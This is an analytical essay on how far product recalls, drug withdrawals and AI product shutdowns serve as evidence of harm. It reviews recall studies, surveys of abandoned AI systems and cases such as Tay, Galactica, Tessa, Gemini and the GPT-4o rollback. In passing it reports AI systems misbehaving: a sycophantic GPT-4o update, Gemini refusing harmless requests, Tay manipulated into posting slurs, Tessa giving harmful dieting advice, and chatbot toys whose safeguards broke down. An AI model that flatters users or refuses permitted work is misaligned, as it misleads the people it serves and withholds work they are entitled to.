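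Some clustering is also to be expected because recalls are so common. Over the 48 years there was one every five or six days on average, so a typical 34-day stretch would contain about six even without herding. Mukherjee and colleagues allow for differences between firms and between quarters of the year and still find an effect, but it is smaller than the 73% figure implies. In one of their checks, a recall raised the probability of another on each of the next 15 days by 2% to 8% of its usual level.

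The delays are better evidence that timing is unreliable. Carmakers must send the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a chronology of the events behind each recall. Astvansh and colleagues used these chronologies to count the days between when a company first learned of a defect and when it issued the recall. The average ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. General Motors took anywhere from 5 days to 2,581, or about seven years. The companies reported the starting dates themselves, but Astvansh and colleagues checked them against more than 1.6 million customer complaints and found an earlier complaint about the same defect for only 21 of the recalls.

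Car companies seem to act more slowly when the harm is greater, whereas OpenAI's quick rollback suggested that speed might be a sign of harm. Companies took longer to issue recalls that affected more vehicles, and Astvansh and colleagues cite earlier work by Eilert and colleagues that found the same for severe defects. A serious fault may take longer to investigate, and it gives the company more to lose. So a learner that took a slow recall as a sign of a minor fault would often be wrong.

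Even with hindsight, people can disagree about a recall. Between 2008 and 2010, Toyota recalled almost ten million vehicles over reports of unintended acceleration. Ball and colleagues cite this recall as perhaps unnecessary, made under intense pressure from customers, regulators and the media. But the clustering study, which Ball co-wrote, treats it as too late, coming after 37 deaths, in a passage quoted by Roddel (2021) in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*. An AI learning from recalls therefore can't assume that the record shows which decisions were right.

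The date of a recall is the weakest evidence of how dangerous a car is. The absence of a recall is not much better, because the maker may have known about a fault for a year or more without recalling the car.

### What drug withdrawals reveal

The FDA approved 740 new drugs from 1980 to 2009. By December 2010, companies had discontinued 118 of them, only 26 mainly for safety. The other 92 (78%) were discontinued mainly for other reasons, such as poor sales, so a discontinuation looks like weak evidence of danger.

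It is stronger than it looks, because companies kept most of their drugs on sale. Leaving out the 26 safety cases, they discontinued 92 of 714 drugs, or about 13%. Call this rate b, and suppose that it is the same for harmful and harmless drugs. Suppose also that all 26 safety cases really were harmful, and let s be the share of harmful drugs that safety withdrawals catch. The likelihood ratio of a discontinuation is then

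[s + (1 − s)b] / b

If safety withdrawals catch every harmful drug, the ratio is 7.8. If they catch half, it is 4.4, and if they catch a tenth, it is 1.7. All three ratios are above 1, so a discontinuation is evidence of harm in each case, but at 1.7 it is weaker evidence than a shutdown in the earlier example of 1,000 systems, where the ratio was 3. We can't tell from the record of discontinued drugs which share is closest to the truth, because the share depends on harmful drugs that nobody has identified.

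A learner could do better by counting only withdrawals for safety, provided that companies and regulators give their reasons honestly, which they don't always do. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) collected such cases from around the world, leaving out 75 products that companies had withdrawn for commercial reasons. Nearly all of the remaining 462 left the market between 1953 and 2013, most often because of liver damage. Deaths were among the reasons for a quarter of the withdrawals.

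Drugs are a better test than cars in one respect, because many regulators judge the same product. If withdrawal depended only on danger, regulators should mostly agree, but 179 of the 462 products (39%) left the market in only one country, and just 43 (9%) left it everywhere. These figures overstate the disagreement, because Onakpoya and colleagues did not know where each drug had been approved, and a drug sold in only one country can be withdrawn only there.

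*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier review by the same researchers, gives firmer evidence that countries disagree. It covers 95 drugs for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal. At least 16 stayed on sale in some countries after two or more other countries had withdrawn them. Norway and Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

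Some of these differences may be reasonable, since a side effect may be more common in one population than another, and a risky drug may be worth keeping where the alternatives cost too much. Others have more to do with the regulator than the drug. The 2016 review counted 309 products withdrawn in Europe and 63 in Africa, where many countries have little capacity to monitor side effects. If a country has no working system for reporting side effects, a drug's continued sale there is not evidence that it is safe.

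The evidence behind the withdrawals was often weak. For about 71% of the 462, the best available evidence was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients or small groups. A case report can't rule out that the patient would have fallen ill anyway, so some of these drugs may have been safer than regulators thought. The share of withdrawals that relied on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the later group had only 26 drugs.

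The decisions may have been right even where the evidence was thin. After New Zealand removed the asthma drug fenoterol, deaths from asthma fell markedly. When the supplement L-tryptophan came off the market in 1989, cases of the muscle and blood disorder linked to it also fell. Other changes at the same time could have caused these declines, but the declines are about the best evidence in these records of the harm the products would have kept causing.

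Regulators and companies were slow to act. The median time from the first report of a side effect to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Of 81 drugs launched after 1950 and later withdrawn over deaths, 38 (47%) were not withdrawn anywhere until more than two years after the first reported death. The first report is rarely enough to justify a withdrawal, so part of the delay is time spent establishing the cause. But the medians leave out harmful drugs that are still on sale, which have already lasted longer than many of the drugs in the reviews.

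The delay also depends on how a drug kills. Drugs withdrawn because of fatal overdoses stayed on sale for an average of 13 years after the first reported death, compared with 4 years for drugs that killed at normal doses. Perhaps regulators blamed patients for the overdoses, or thought the drugs were safe when used properly. In either case, they considered more than the number of deaths.

Withdrawal for safety is therefore fairly good evidence that a drug is dangerous, though its date is a poor guide to how dangerous. The absence of a withdrawal is the weakest evidence, especially in a single country or in the first few years after a warning.

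### Recalls of AI medical devices

Of these products, medical devices that use AI are the most similar to the systems an uncertain learner would be watching. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that the FDA uses "recall" in the looser sense, which covers corrections as well as removals. Ball mentions a recall that fixed a hazardous software bug in half a million heart devices. As with OpenAI's rollback, such a recall is evidence against the faulty version, not against the device itself.

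Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls of AI devices and found that software design caused 42% of them, compared with 7% of recalls of other devices that the FDA had cleared by the same route. In another 23%, the company was still investigating the cause. These companies evidently acted before they knew the cause, which managers in the recall experiment were reluctant to do.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (August 2025), covered 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall and a device as one event, so a single fault across a product line could produce several. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events.

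About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared by the usual route. The early peak remains when Lee and colleagues adjust for the many devices that were too new to have had a later recall. They estimate that 3.4% of devices have a first recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. Timing may be more informative for these devices than for cars, since an early recall suggests a fault that better testing before sale might have caught.

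Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require tests on patients. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical trials was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". But companies that run trials may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain the link. *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) describes a prediction model in which the number of trial patients was the strongest predictor of a recall, but its developers built it on the same dataset, so it adds little independent support.

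The difference between public and private companies was larger still. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. After a similar adjustment, their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Dai told Healthcare Brew (2025) that this was a surprise because the team had expected public companies to manage risk better. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch devices too soon.

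Alternatively, public companies' devices may be no more dangerous than private companies' devices. If public companies sell more units, more doctors use each device and more faults come to light. Large companies may also have more staff to investigate complaints and file recall paperwork. If so, the low recall rate at private companies would mean that fewer people were looking for faults, and a learner that took it as a sign of safety would be mistaken. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't adjust for how many people used each device.

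A third explanation is that public companies make different kinds of device. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which companies had recalled 43. The median time to recall was 458 days. Some of their figures are these, with the three kinds of safety record combined into one row:

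| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |
| Safety problem on record | 77 | 27% |
| No safety problem on record | 826 | 2.7% |

The link the table suggests between missing clinical studies and recalls is uncertain once other features of the devices are taken into account. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for those features, devices with missing information on clinical studies had a recall rate only 39% higher, with a plausible range from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. Combining software with hardware had a much clearer effect, with a rate 4.5 times as high and a range that stayed well above 1. If public companies make more of the scanners and other machines, this could explain part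 of their higher recall rate in the earlier study, which did not adjust for hardware. The two studies drew on the same FDA list, so they are closer to two analyses of much the same devices than to independent samples.

The last two rows of the table come closest to giving both h and f. A device has a safety problem on record if somebody reported one to the FDA's adverse event database, or if its manufacturer issued a safety notice in one of 18 European countries. If we treat such a record as a stand-in for harm, h is about 27% and f is about 2.7%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10.

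That is probably too high. A manufacturer's safety notice in Europe often covers the same correction that counts as a recall in the United States, so the two are hardly separate evidence. Some reports may also have come after the recall, and widely used devices get more reports and more recalls whether or not they are dangerous. Among devices that appear in the FDA's database but have no European notice, the recall rate is 17% and the ratio is about 6.

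Even with the ratio of 10, the absence of a recall would be poor evidence of safety. If a device has a 10% chance of being harmful, as before, a recall would raise that to 53%, but no recall would lower it only to 8%. Companies had recalled so few devices, even among those with known problems, that nearly every harmful device would go without a recall, just as harmless ones do. Absence is the weakest evidence in this record too, and the lack of testing makes it weaker. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), most cleared devices have no linked study of whether they improved patients' health. Such a device could harm patients for years without its maker having any reason to recall it.

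## Why do organisations abandon AI systems?

There is no official list of abandoned hiring software, chatbots or police algorithms like the lists of recalled devices that medical regulators publish. Researchers who want to know why organisations give up on such systems have to find cases in press reports, court papers, incident databases and surveys. Abandonment means an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system, whether or not the system ever reached the public.

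Three studies have each collected dozens of cases and recorded why organisations abandoned the systems. Harm is the main reason in some samples and a minor one in others, largely because the researchers looked for cases in different places.

### Two samples with opposite answers

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, drew their first sample from the AIAAIC repository, a public database where people report AI incidents and controversies. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries, and in 143 of them the field describing the organisation's response contained a word such as "suspension", "withdrawal" or "scrapped". Chappidi and Singh dropped 52 of these because no AI system was involved, or because the organisation had only updated the system or had later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which had already been in use.

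The second sample came from a survey of people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. Excluding those without a relevant role left 28 respondents, who described 17 systems. Their organisations had abandoned 12 of these. The other 5 went ahead, although the respondents thought they should have been abandoned.

Chappidi and Singh sorted the reasons into six categories, and a case could fall into several.

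| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or loss of privacy | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback or pressure from users, staff, experts or campaigners | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Problems in development, such as missing data or poor accuracy | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
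| Resource constraints, such as cost or lack of expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

These counts come from the paper's table. Its text gives slightly different figures for the database: 48 for feedback, 38 for legal concerns, 26 for development problems and 3 for organisational dynamics. The contrast between the two samples is the same with either set of figures.

The five systems that went ahead don't belong in a count of shutdown decisions. Without them, 3 of 12 survey cases involved ethical concerns and 6 of 12 involved resource constraints, so the contrast is a little weaker but still large.

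Most of the survey cases are mundane. One team tried to build its own language model to compete with industry, but it had too little data and found it easier to buy an existing tool. Another wanted to identify fraudulent cryptocurrency users but had no reliable way to confirm which users were fraudsters. For an AI learning from shutdown decisions, the end of these projects alone would be little evidence that either was dangerous.

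### How selection produces the contrast

A system usually enters an incident database because somebody outside the organisation noticed a problem and recorded it. If a company quietly drops a project because the data were poor, there is no incident to report, but the people who worked on the project may mention it in a survey.

Comparing the two samples gives a rough idea of how strong this selection is. In the database, 81 abandoned systems involved ethical concerns and 10 did not, odds of about 8 to 1. In the survey, 3 abandoned systems involved ethical concerns and 9 did not, odds of 1 to 3. If the survey reflected the true mix, an abandonment that involved ethical concerns would be about 24 times as likely to end up in the database as one that did not.

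Twelve cases are too few to make that figure reliable, and the survey has its own biases. Chappidi and Singh recruited through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops, and respondents chose which projects to describe. Some may have left out their employer's worst failures, even though the survey was anonymous. The true share of abandonments that involve ethical concerns probably lies between the two samples' figures, which are very far apart.

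Selection also affects which reasons researchers can see. Outsiders can read a complaint or a court ruling, but they rarely learn what managers said about the budget. Chappidi and Singh acknowledge that external reports may miss resource constraints and organisational dynamics. A shortage of resources was visible from outside in 4 of the 91 cases, but it may have played a part in many more.

### One shutdown, three explanations

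Alpaca shows that the reason for a shutdown can be hard to record even when the organisation has given one. Researchers at Stanford University built the language model for less than $600 by further training Meta's LLaMA model. They put a public demonstration online in March 2023 and closed it within days, on 21 March, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

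Critics had objected that Alpaca could spread misinformation. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) added a notice to *Alpaca*, their announcement of the model, saying that they had mostly achieved their research goal and citing "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". Chappidi and Singh write that Stanford's public statement discussed only the cost of running Alpaca, which leaves out the filters and the research goal. They suggest that cost may persuade organisations to drop a system where ethical concerns alone would not.

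Journalists interpreted the statement about Alpaca differently. Futurism reported concerns over costs "and more importantly, safety", although the statement did not rank its reasons. Gizmodo noted that there was no explanation of exactly what had gone wrong. An AI learning from the shutdown could attribute it to cost, harm or the end of an experiment, depending on which source it believed.

The researchers left the source code public, so other people could still build a similar model cheaply. If the researchers had thought the model too dangerous to exist, they would presumably have tried to withdraw the code too. The shutdown is therefore better evidence about an open demonstration with weak filters than about the model behind it.

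### Campaigns against algorithms

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm, 24 of which had succeeded in at least one place. They define abandonment as a decision to stop because of actual or potential harm, so a system that an organisation dropped purely to save money would not count. They chose the 40 for variety and good documentation, and stopped adding cases once new ones no longer suggested new themes. The 60% success rate in this sample therefore can't be used to estimate h, the share of harmful systems that people stop.

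A campaign against a system also doesn't prove that the system is harmful. One of the 40 campaigns targeted a New Zealand tool that adjusted patients' places on surgery waiting lists to make care fairer for Māori, Pasifika, rural and poorer patients. Critics called the tool racial discrimination.

Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing altogether:

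1. Discovery: the public learns that an algorithm exists or that it may be harmful.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence, for example by testing the algorithm or requesting official records.
3. Dissemination: they publicise what they have found.
4. Dialogue: the algorithm's owner responds, sometimes by denying the problem.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the algorithm, abandons it or carries on, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
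6. Death: the owner stops using the algorithm, and the people it affected may seek redress.

In February 2017, without telling the public, Pittsburgh began a trial of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University revealed the trial in a paper in October 2018, and students there began requesting records. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, the students started a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures, and the city said the trial had ended. The city council banned predictive policing that September. Nothing in this timeline suggests that the software had become more dangerous by 2020, but many more people were paying attention to policing.

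An algorithm's owner can also go through most of these phases and still keep it. Jordan uses an algorithm to decide which families receive cash assistance, and Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents about it in 2021. After complaints that the predicted payments were arbitrary, officials changed the algorithm to predict eligibility instead of payment amounts. Jordan was still using it when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

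Organisations withdrew consumer products faster than algorithms they used on people who might not have known about them. Users can see what a product does and post the evidence, and owners took down some chatbots in the sample within days. By contrast, Oregon had spent four years trying out a tool for predicting child abuse and neglect when the Associated Press published a story about such tools. A US senator asked the state's human services department about racial bias, and two weeks after the story the department decided to stop using the tool. Johnson and colleagues found that press coverage was often the turning point, and that owners were more likely to respond promptly to criticism that had spread widely online.

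Organisations were less likely to abandon an algorithm when other systems depended on it. A standalone chatbot is easy to switch off. When a US court ruled against Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care, officials still had to decide how much care each person should get, and they scrambled to find another method. An agency that relies heavily on an algorithm therefore has more reason to keep it, even though a fault in it could affect more people.

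These comparisons are qualitative, and Johnson and colleagues did not adjust for how serious the harms were. But if visibility matters as much as they suggest, a learner that pools different kinds of system could mistake evidence of harm for evidence of safety. Suppose that people stop 80% of harmful consumer products and 40% of harmless ones, but only 20% of harmful government tools and 10% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both groups, so a shutdown is evidence of harm in each. Suppose also that 80% of harmful systems are government tools, while 80% of harmless systems are consumer products. Overall, people then stop 32% of harmful systems and 34% of harmless ones. The pooled ratio is just under 1, so the learner would treat a shutdown as very weak evidence of safety.

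### Why public bodies cancel systems

Public bodies most often had doubts about whether the system worked. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled by September 2020. The researchers, who belong to a group called the Data Justice Lab, consulted experts and searched news reports and government documents. Their counts by reason overlap, with an average of 2.4 reasons per system:

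| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government concern about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
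| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

The row for privacy, fairness and bias, with 13 systems, understates how often harm was a concern because it covers only the government's own concerns. Campaigners, journalists and people who went to court often objected to harm too, but the table counts those cases by who objected rather than by what they objected to.

An ineffective system can also cause harm if people rely on its answers, as some of these governments did. Australia's automated debt system, robodebt, sent thousands of incorrect demands for repayment. In Michigan, a system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their homes.

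Other systems were not very useful. Redden and Grant's *Learning from cancelled systems*, an early summary of the same research, reports that some made so many errors that they added work instead of saving it. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried predictive policing for four years, commissioned an independent review and decided not to continue. A learner that knew only that a government had doubted a system's effectiveness couldn't tell whether the system had harmed people, as robodebt did, or only wasted officials' time.

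Harmful systems can also stay in use for a long time. Robodebt ran for nearly four years and the Michigan system for two, despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. In Indiana, thousands of people lost food stamps, health cover and other benefits under an automated system, and the company that ran it still expected the state to honour the contract. A public system that is still running has not necessarily passed any test, and the same is true of a drug still on the market in the first few years after a warning.

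Governments may also sometimes abandon systems that do more good than harm. School officials in Boston used an algorithm to plan bus routes so that pick-up times would be fairer across the city, an effort that the American Civil Liberties Union called admirable. They had not consulted parents first, and they dropped the plan after protests about the disruption. Disruption is a real harm, so it isn't clear that stopping was wrong. But the size of a protest is a poor measure of net harm, because it depends partly on how many people the change takes by surprise.

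Redden and colleagues classed nearly a third of the 61 cases as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, so these cases provide little information about any particular product. Agencies had already put 31 of the remaining systems into use. Seventeen of those cancellations involved press investigations, and 18 involved official reviews or legal challenges.

A court order is easy to identify as the reason for a cancellation, but Redden and colleagues found it harder to judge how much a newspaper story had influenced officials. Their counts show which pressures were present, but some of these may have made no difference.

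### Systems that come back

An abandoned system may reappear elsewhere. Los Angeles, Palo Alto and other US cities stopped using predictive policing software from PredPol. According to Johnson and colleagues, public records later showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of other cities. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, the maker of another policing product, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept maintaining versions of the software.

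Chappidi and Singh found similar cases among the incidents they excluded. Uber suspended its self-driving vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to operate in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and, years later, appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the rest of the product.

The two studies count such cases differently. Johnson and colleagues treat a product as abandoned if at least one customer has dropped it, so they count PredPol. Chappidi and Singh left out systems that had only moved, paused or lost a feature. An AI trained on both datasets would be learning from two definitions of a shutdown, and the same history could count as a shutdown under one and as continued use under the other.

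An organisation's return to an abandoned system can help explain why it stopped, if the reason for the return is known. Several survey respondents said their organisations would probably revisit an abandoned project, for instance when staff had more time. If a team revives a project unchanged once it has the staff, lack of staff was probably the real reason for stopping. The PredPol case is harder to interpret because other cities may have disagreed about the harm, cared less about it, or never heard the objections.

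### Why none of the samples yields a likelihood ratio

To calculate a likelihood ratio, a researcher needs comparable harmful and harmless systems and has to know how many of each people stopped and how many they left running. Each sample is missing at least part of this:

| Sample | Stopped | Left running |
|---|---|---|
| Chappidi and Singh, incident database | 91, mostly with ethical concerns | Other incidents, but no ordinary harmless systems |
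| Chappidi and Singh, survey | 12, mostly without ethical concerns | 5 that respondents would have stopped, 23 that they thought justified |
| Johnson and colleagues | 24, all accused of harm | 16, all accused of harm |
| Redden and colleagues | 61, for mixed reasons | None |

Dividing the 91 abandoned systems by the 2,109 entries in the incident database gives about 4%, but this is not a reliable estimate of h, the share of harmful systems that people stop. The keyword search misses any abandonment that the response field doesn't mention, and some entries don't involve an AI system. The ratio also requires f, which can't be estimated from this database because it contains no harmless systems.

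The survey comes closest to having all four groups, because respondents also described systems they were glad to have continued. However, they judged whether a project deserved to go ahead, rather than whether it would do harm. None of the five systems they would have stopped involved ethical concerns. In one case, the respondent had warned that the system might invent information, but the client wanted a product with AI in it. The survey also does not show how many of the 12 abandoned systems would have harmed anyone.

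By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals the odds that a stopped system is harmful divided by the odds that any given system is harmful. Researchers could therefore estimate it from a representative sample of stopped systems if they also knew how common harmful systems were.

Suppose that one system in ten is harmful, as in the earlier example of 1,000 systems, so the odds of harm are 1 to 9. Suppose also, generously, that a stopped system was harmful exactly when ethical concerns contributed to the decision to stop it. The incident database then gives a likelihood ratio of about 73, which would make abandonment close to proof of harm. The 12 abandoned systems in the survey give a ratio of 3. One more case with ethical concerns among those 12 would raise the ratio to 4.5, and one fewer would lower it to 1.8.

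## Why were some AI products pulled and others left running?

Comparing similar products can sometimes separate harm from the other causes of a shutdown, which counting abandoned systems can't do. If two chatbots have much the same fault and only one goes offline, something besides the fault probably explains why.

Company statements and news reports make it possible to date six well-known withdrawals fairly closely:

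| Product | What the company or charity did | Time since release | Time since public criticism began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, 2016) | Took it offline | Under a day | Under a day |
| Galactica demo (Meta, 2022) | Took it offline | Three days | Under three days |
| Tessa (National Eating Disorders Association, 2023) | Disabled it | 15 months | About a day |
| Gemini images of people (Google, 2024) | Paused the feature | Three weeks | A few days |
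| GPT-4o update (OpenAI, 2025) | Restored the earlier version | Four days | Under four days |
| AI images from Instagram accounts (Meta, 2026) | Removed the feature | Three days | Under three days |

Companies pulled the products in the table anywhere from less than a day to 15 months after release, but always within a few days after criticism began. This suggests that companies act on publicity, but only Tessa and the Gemini feature had been out long enough for the two delays to differ much. The table, like the incident database, also leaves out products that companies dropped quietly.

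### From Tay to Gemini

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and said Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious use. Microsoft never relaunched it. Every slur was a public post, so the harm and the publicity happened at the same time, and we can't tell from this case which one Microsoft was responding to.

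Galactica's harm was less obvious. Meta trained the language model on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and released a public demo that could summarise research, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles. It also hallucinated, making up plausible falsehoods, and VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* describes the outcry that followed. In its first statement, which appears in Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*, Meta thanked people for their feedback and said it was pausing the demo, but gave no reason. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had wanted to make sure the demo didn't mislead people into using it.

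Pineau also called Galactica a good model and said it hallucinated less than others, so she apparently didn't consider it unusually harmful. Its research lead, Ross Taylor, blamed the launch. In comments reproduced by Willison (2023), he said an overstretched team of eight had released the model "without checks", relying on four disclaimers about hallucination. Snoswell and Burgess noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (2022) that the code stayed available after the demo closed. As with Alpaca, the shutdown is better evidence about the public demo than about the model behind it.

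Tessa is more revealing, because people had complained about it before. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had offered the chatbot since February 2022, according to Entrepreneur. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in October 2022 NEDA received screenshots in which Tessa advised against "unhealthy" snacks. The charity passed them to Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, and the wording quickly disappeared. Tessa stayed online then, and again after another bad answer that Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says the company fixed early in 2023. NEDA's chief executive did not know which incident he meant.

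At the end of May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa. It told her to eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. She posted about this on social media. NEDA disabled Tessa within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots, saying the chatbot "may have given" harmful information, as Morris reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (2023).

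Tessa was repaired after private complaints and removed after a public one, but publicity alone may not explain the difference because the problems also differed. Calorie targets are more dangerous than snack tips to someone with an eating disorder, and they were harder to fix. By Rauws's account, the snack advice was a fixed script that Cass could edit, whereas NEDA blamed the later advice on an upgrade that let Tessa compose new answers. NEDA was also already facing criticism, because NPR had reported on 24 May that the charity was closing its human helpline and directing people to Tessa. Removing the chatbot did not bring the helpline back, so some people lost both, and that loss should be weighed against the harm NEDA prevented.

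Google made a narrower decision in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people but left the rest of Gemini running. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show people of varied ethnicity but had not allowed for requests where variety made no sense, such as some historical scenes. The tool had also become overcautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan called the results "embarrassing and wrong" and promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Six months later, on 28 August, Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported its return. According to Quartz, paying users who wrote in English got it back first.

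### What OpenAI knew before its rollback

OpenAI had some warning that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic. Before release, it ran automated tests, safety tests and hands-on trials by expert staff. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI later said the automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It gave the users' reactions more weight than the experts' concerns and released the update.

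OpenAI now says this was the wrong decision. It thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test presumably had the same weakness, since it also measured what users liked.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend OpenAI watched usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's account doesn't mention the press, but Willison wrote that week that the flattery was "a big story" and that several journalists had been in touch about it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so user feedback and publicity were probably hard to tell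 apart.

OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that users in its own test had liked, which suggests that companies don't always keep what is popular. But OpenAI lost little by withdrawing it, because the earlier version was ready to use, ChatGPT never went offline, and GPT-4o itself remained in service until it was retired later.

### Withdrawals in 2026

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an AI image generator. One feature let people tag a public Instagram account and make altered images from its contents. Meta had included public accounts by default, so people could use someone's likeness without their knowledge. Meta had removed the feature by 10 July, as Hays reported in *Meta pulls new AI image feature after days of backlash* (2026). Meta said it had "missed the mark", the same phrase Raghavan had used about Gemini.

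This is one of the clearest cases of publicity causing a withdrawal. The default was a design choice, so Meta must have known about it before launch. In those three days, Meta learned how other people felt about it. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) presents such reversals as a consequence of companies' rush to put generative AI into every product.

In two other cases from 2026, shops removed the products. Apple withdrew Talkie, and Amazon and eBay removed chatbot toys. A shop presumably loses less than the manufacturer when a product is removed, so it can act on weaker evidence, but it also has less control over what it has already sold. Brinsa's *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled* criticizes Amazon and eBay for not publicly mentioning warnings or refunds for earlier buyers, although campaigners had asked for both. Safety tests had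 found that the toys' safeguards broke down in conversations lasting 20 to 30 minutes. Toys that children already own are as harmful as they were before the removals, so a learner should count the removals only as an end to sales.

### ChatGPT and Grok

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta closed the Galactica demo. At launch, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and that fixing this would be difficult. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, it made all the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors. ChatGPT stayed online, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

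OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback, partly so that it would refuse inappropriate requests, and had added a filter for unsafe content. Taylor described Galactica as a base model, without that kind of further training. Meta had also advertised Galactica as a tool for science, where people might rely on a made-up fact, and Pineau blamed the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver. Both systems came with warnings about false answers, so the warnings don't explain why only Galactica was pulled.

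Revenue doesn't explain why ChatGPT was left running in its first few weeks either. It was free, and the commentary says its popularity reportedly surprised its builders. Commercial value better explains the years that followed, when withdrawing ChatGPT would have been enormously expensive.

Even if ChatGPT hallucinated no more often than Galactica, it must have produced far more falsehoods, because far more people used it. It must also have done far more good. Whether a product is harmful overall depends on its benefits as well as its harms, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Meta was wrong to pull Galactica or OpenAI was wrong to keep ChatGPT running. The comparison does show that hallucination alone was not enough to cause a shutdown.

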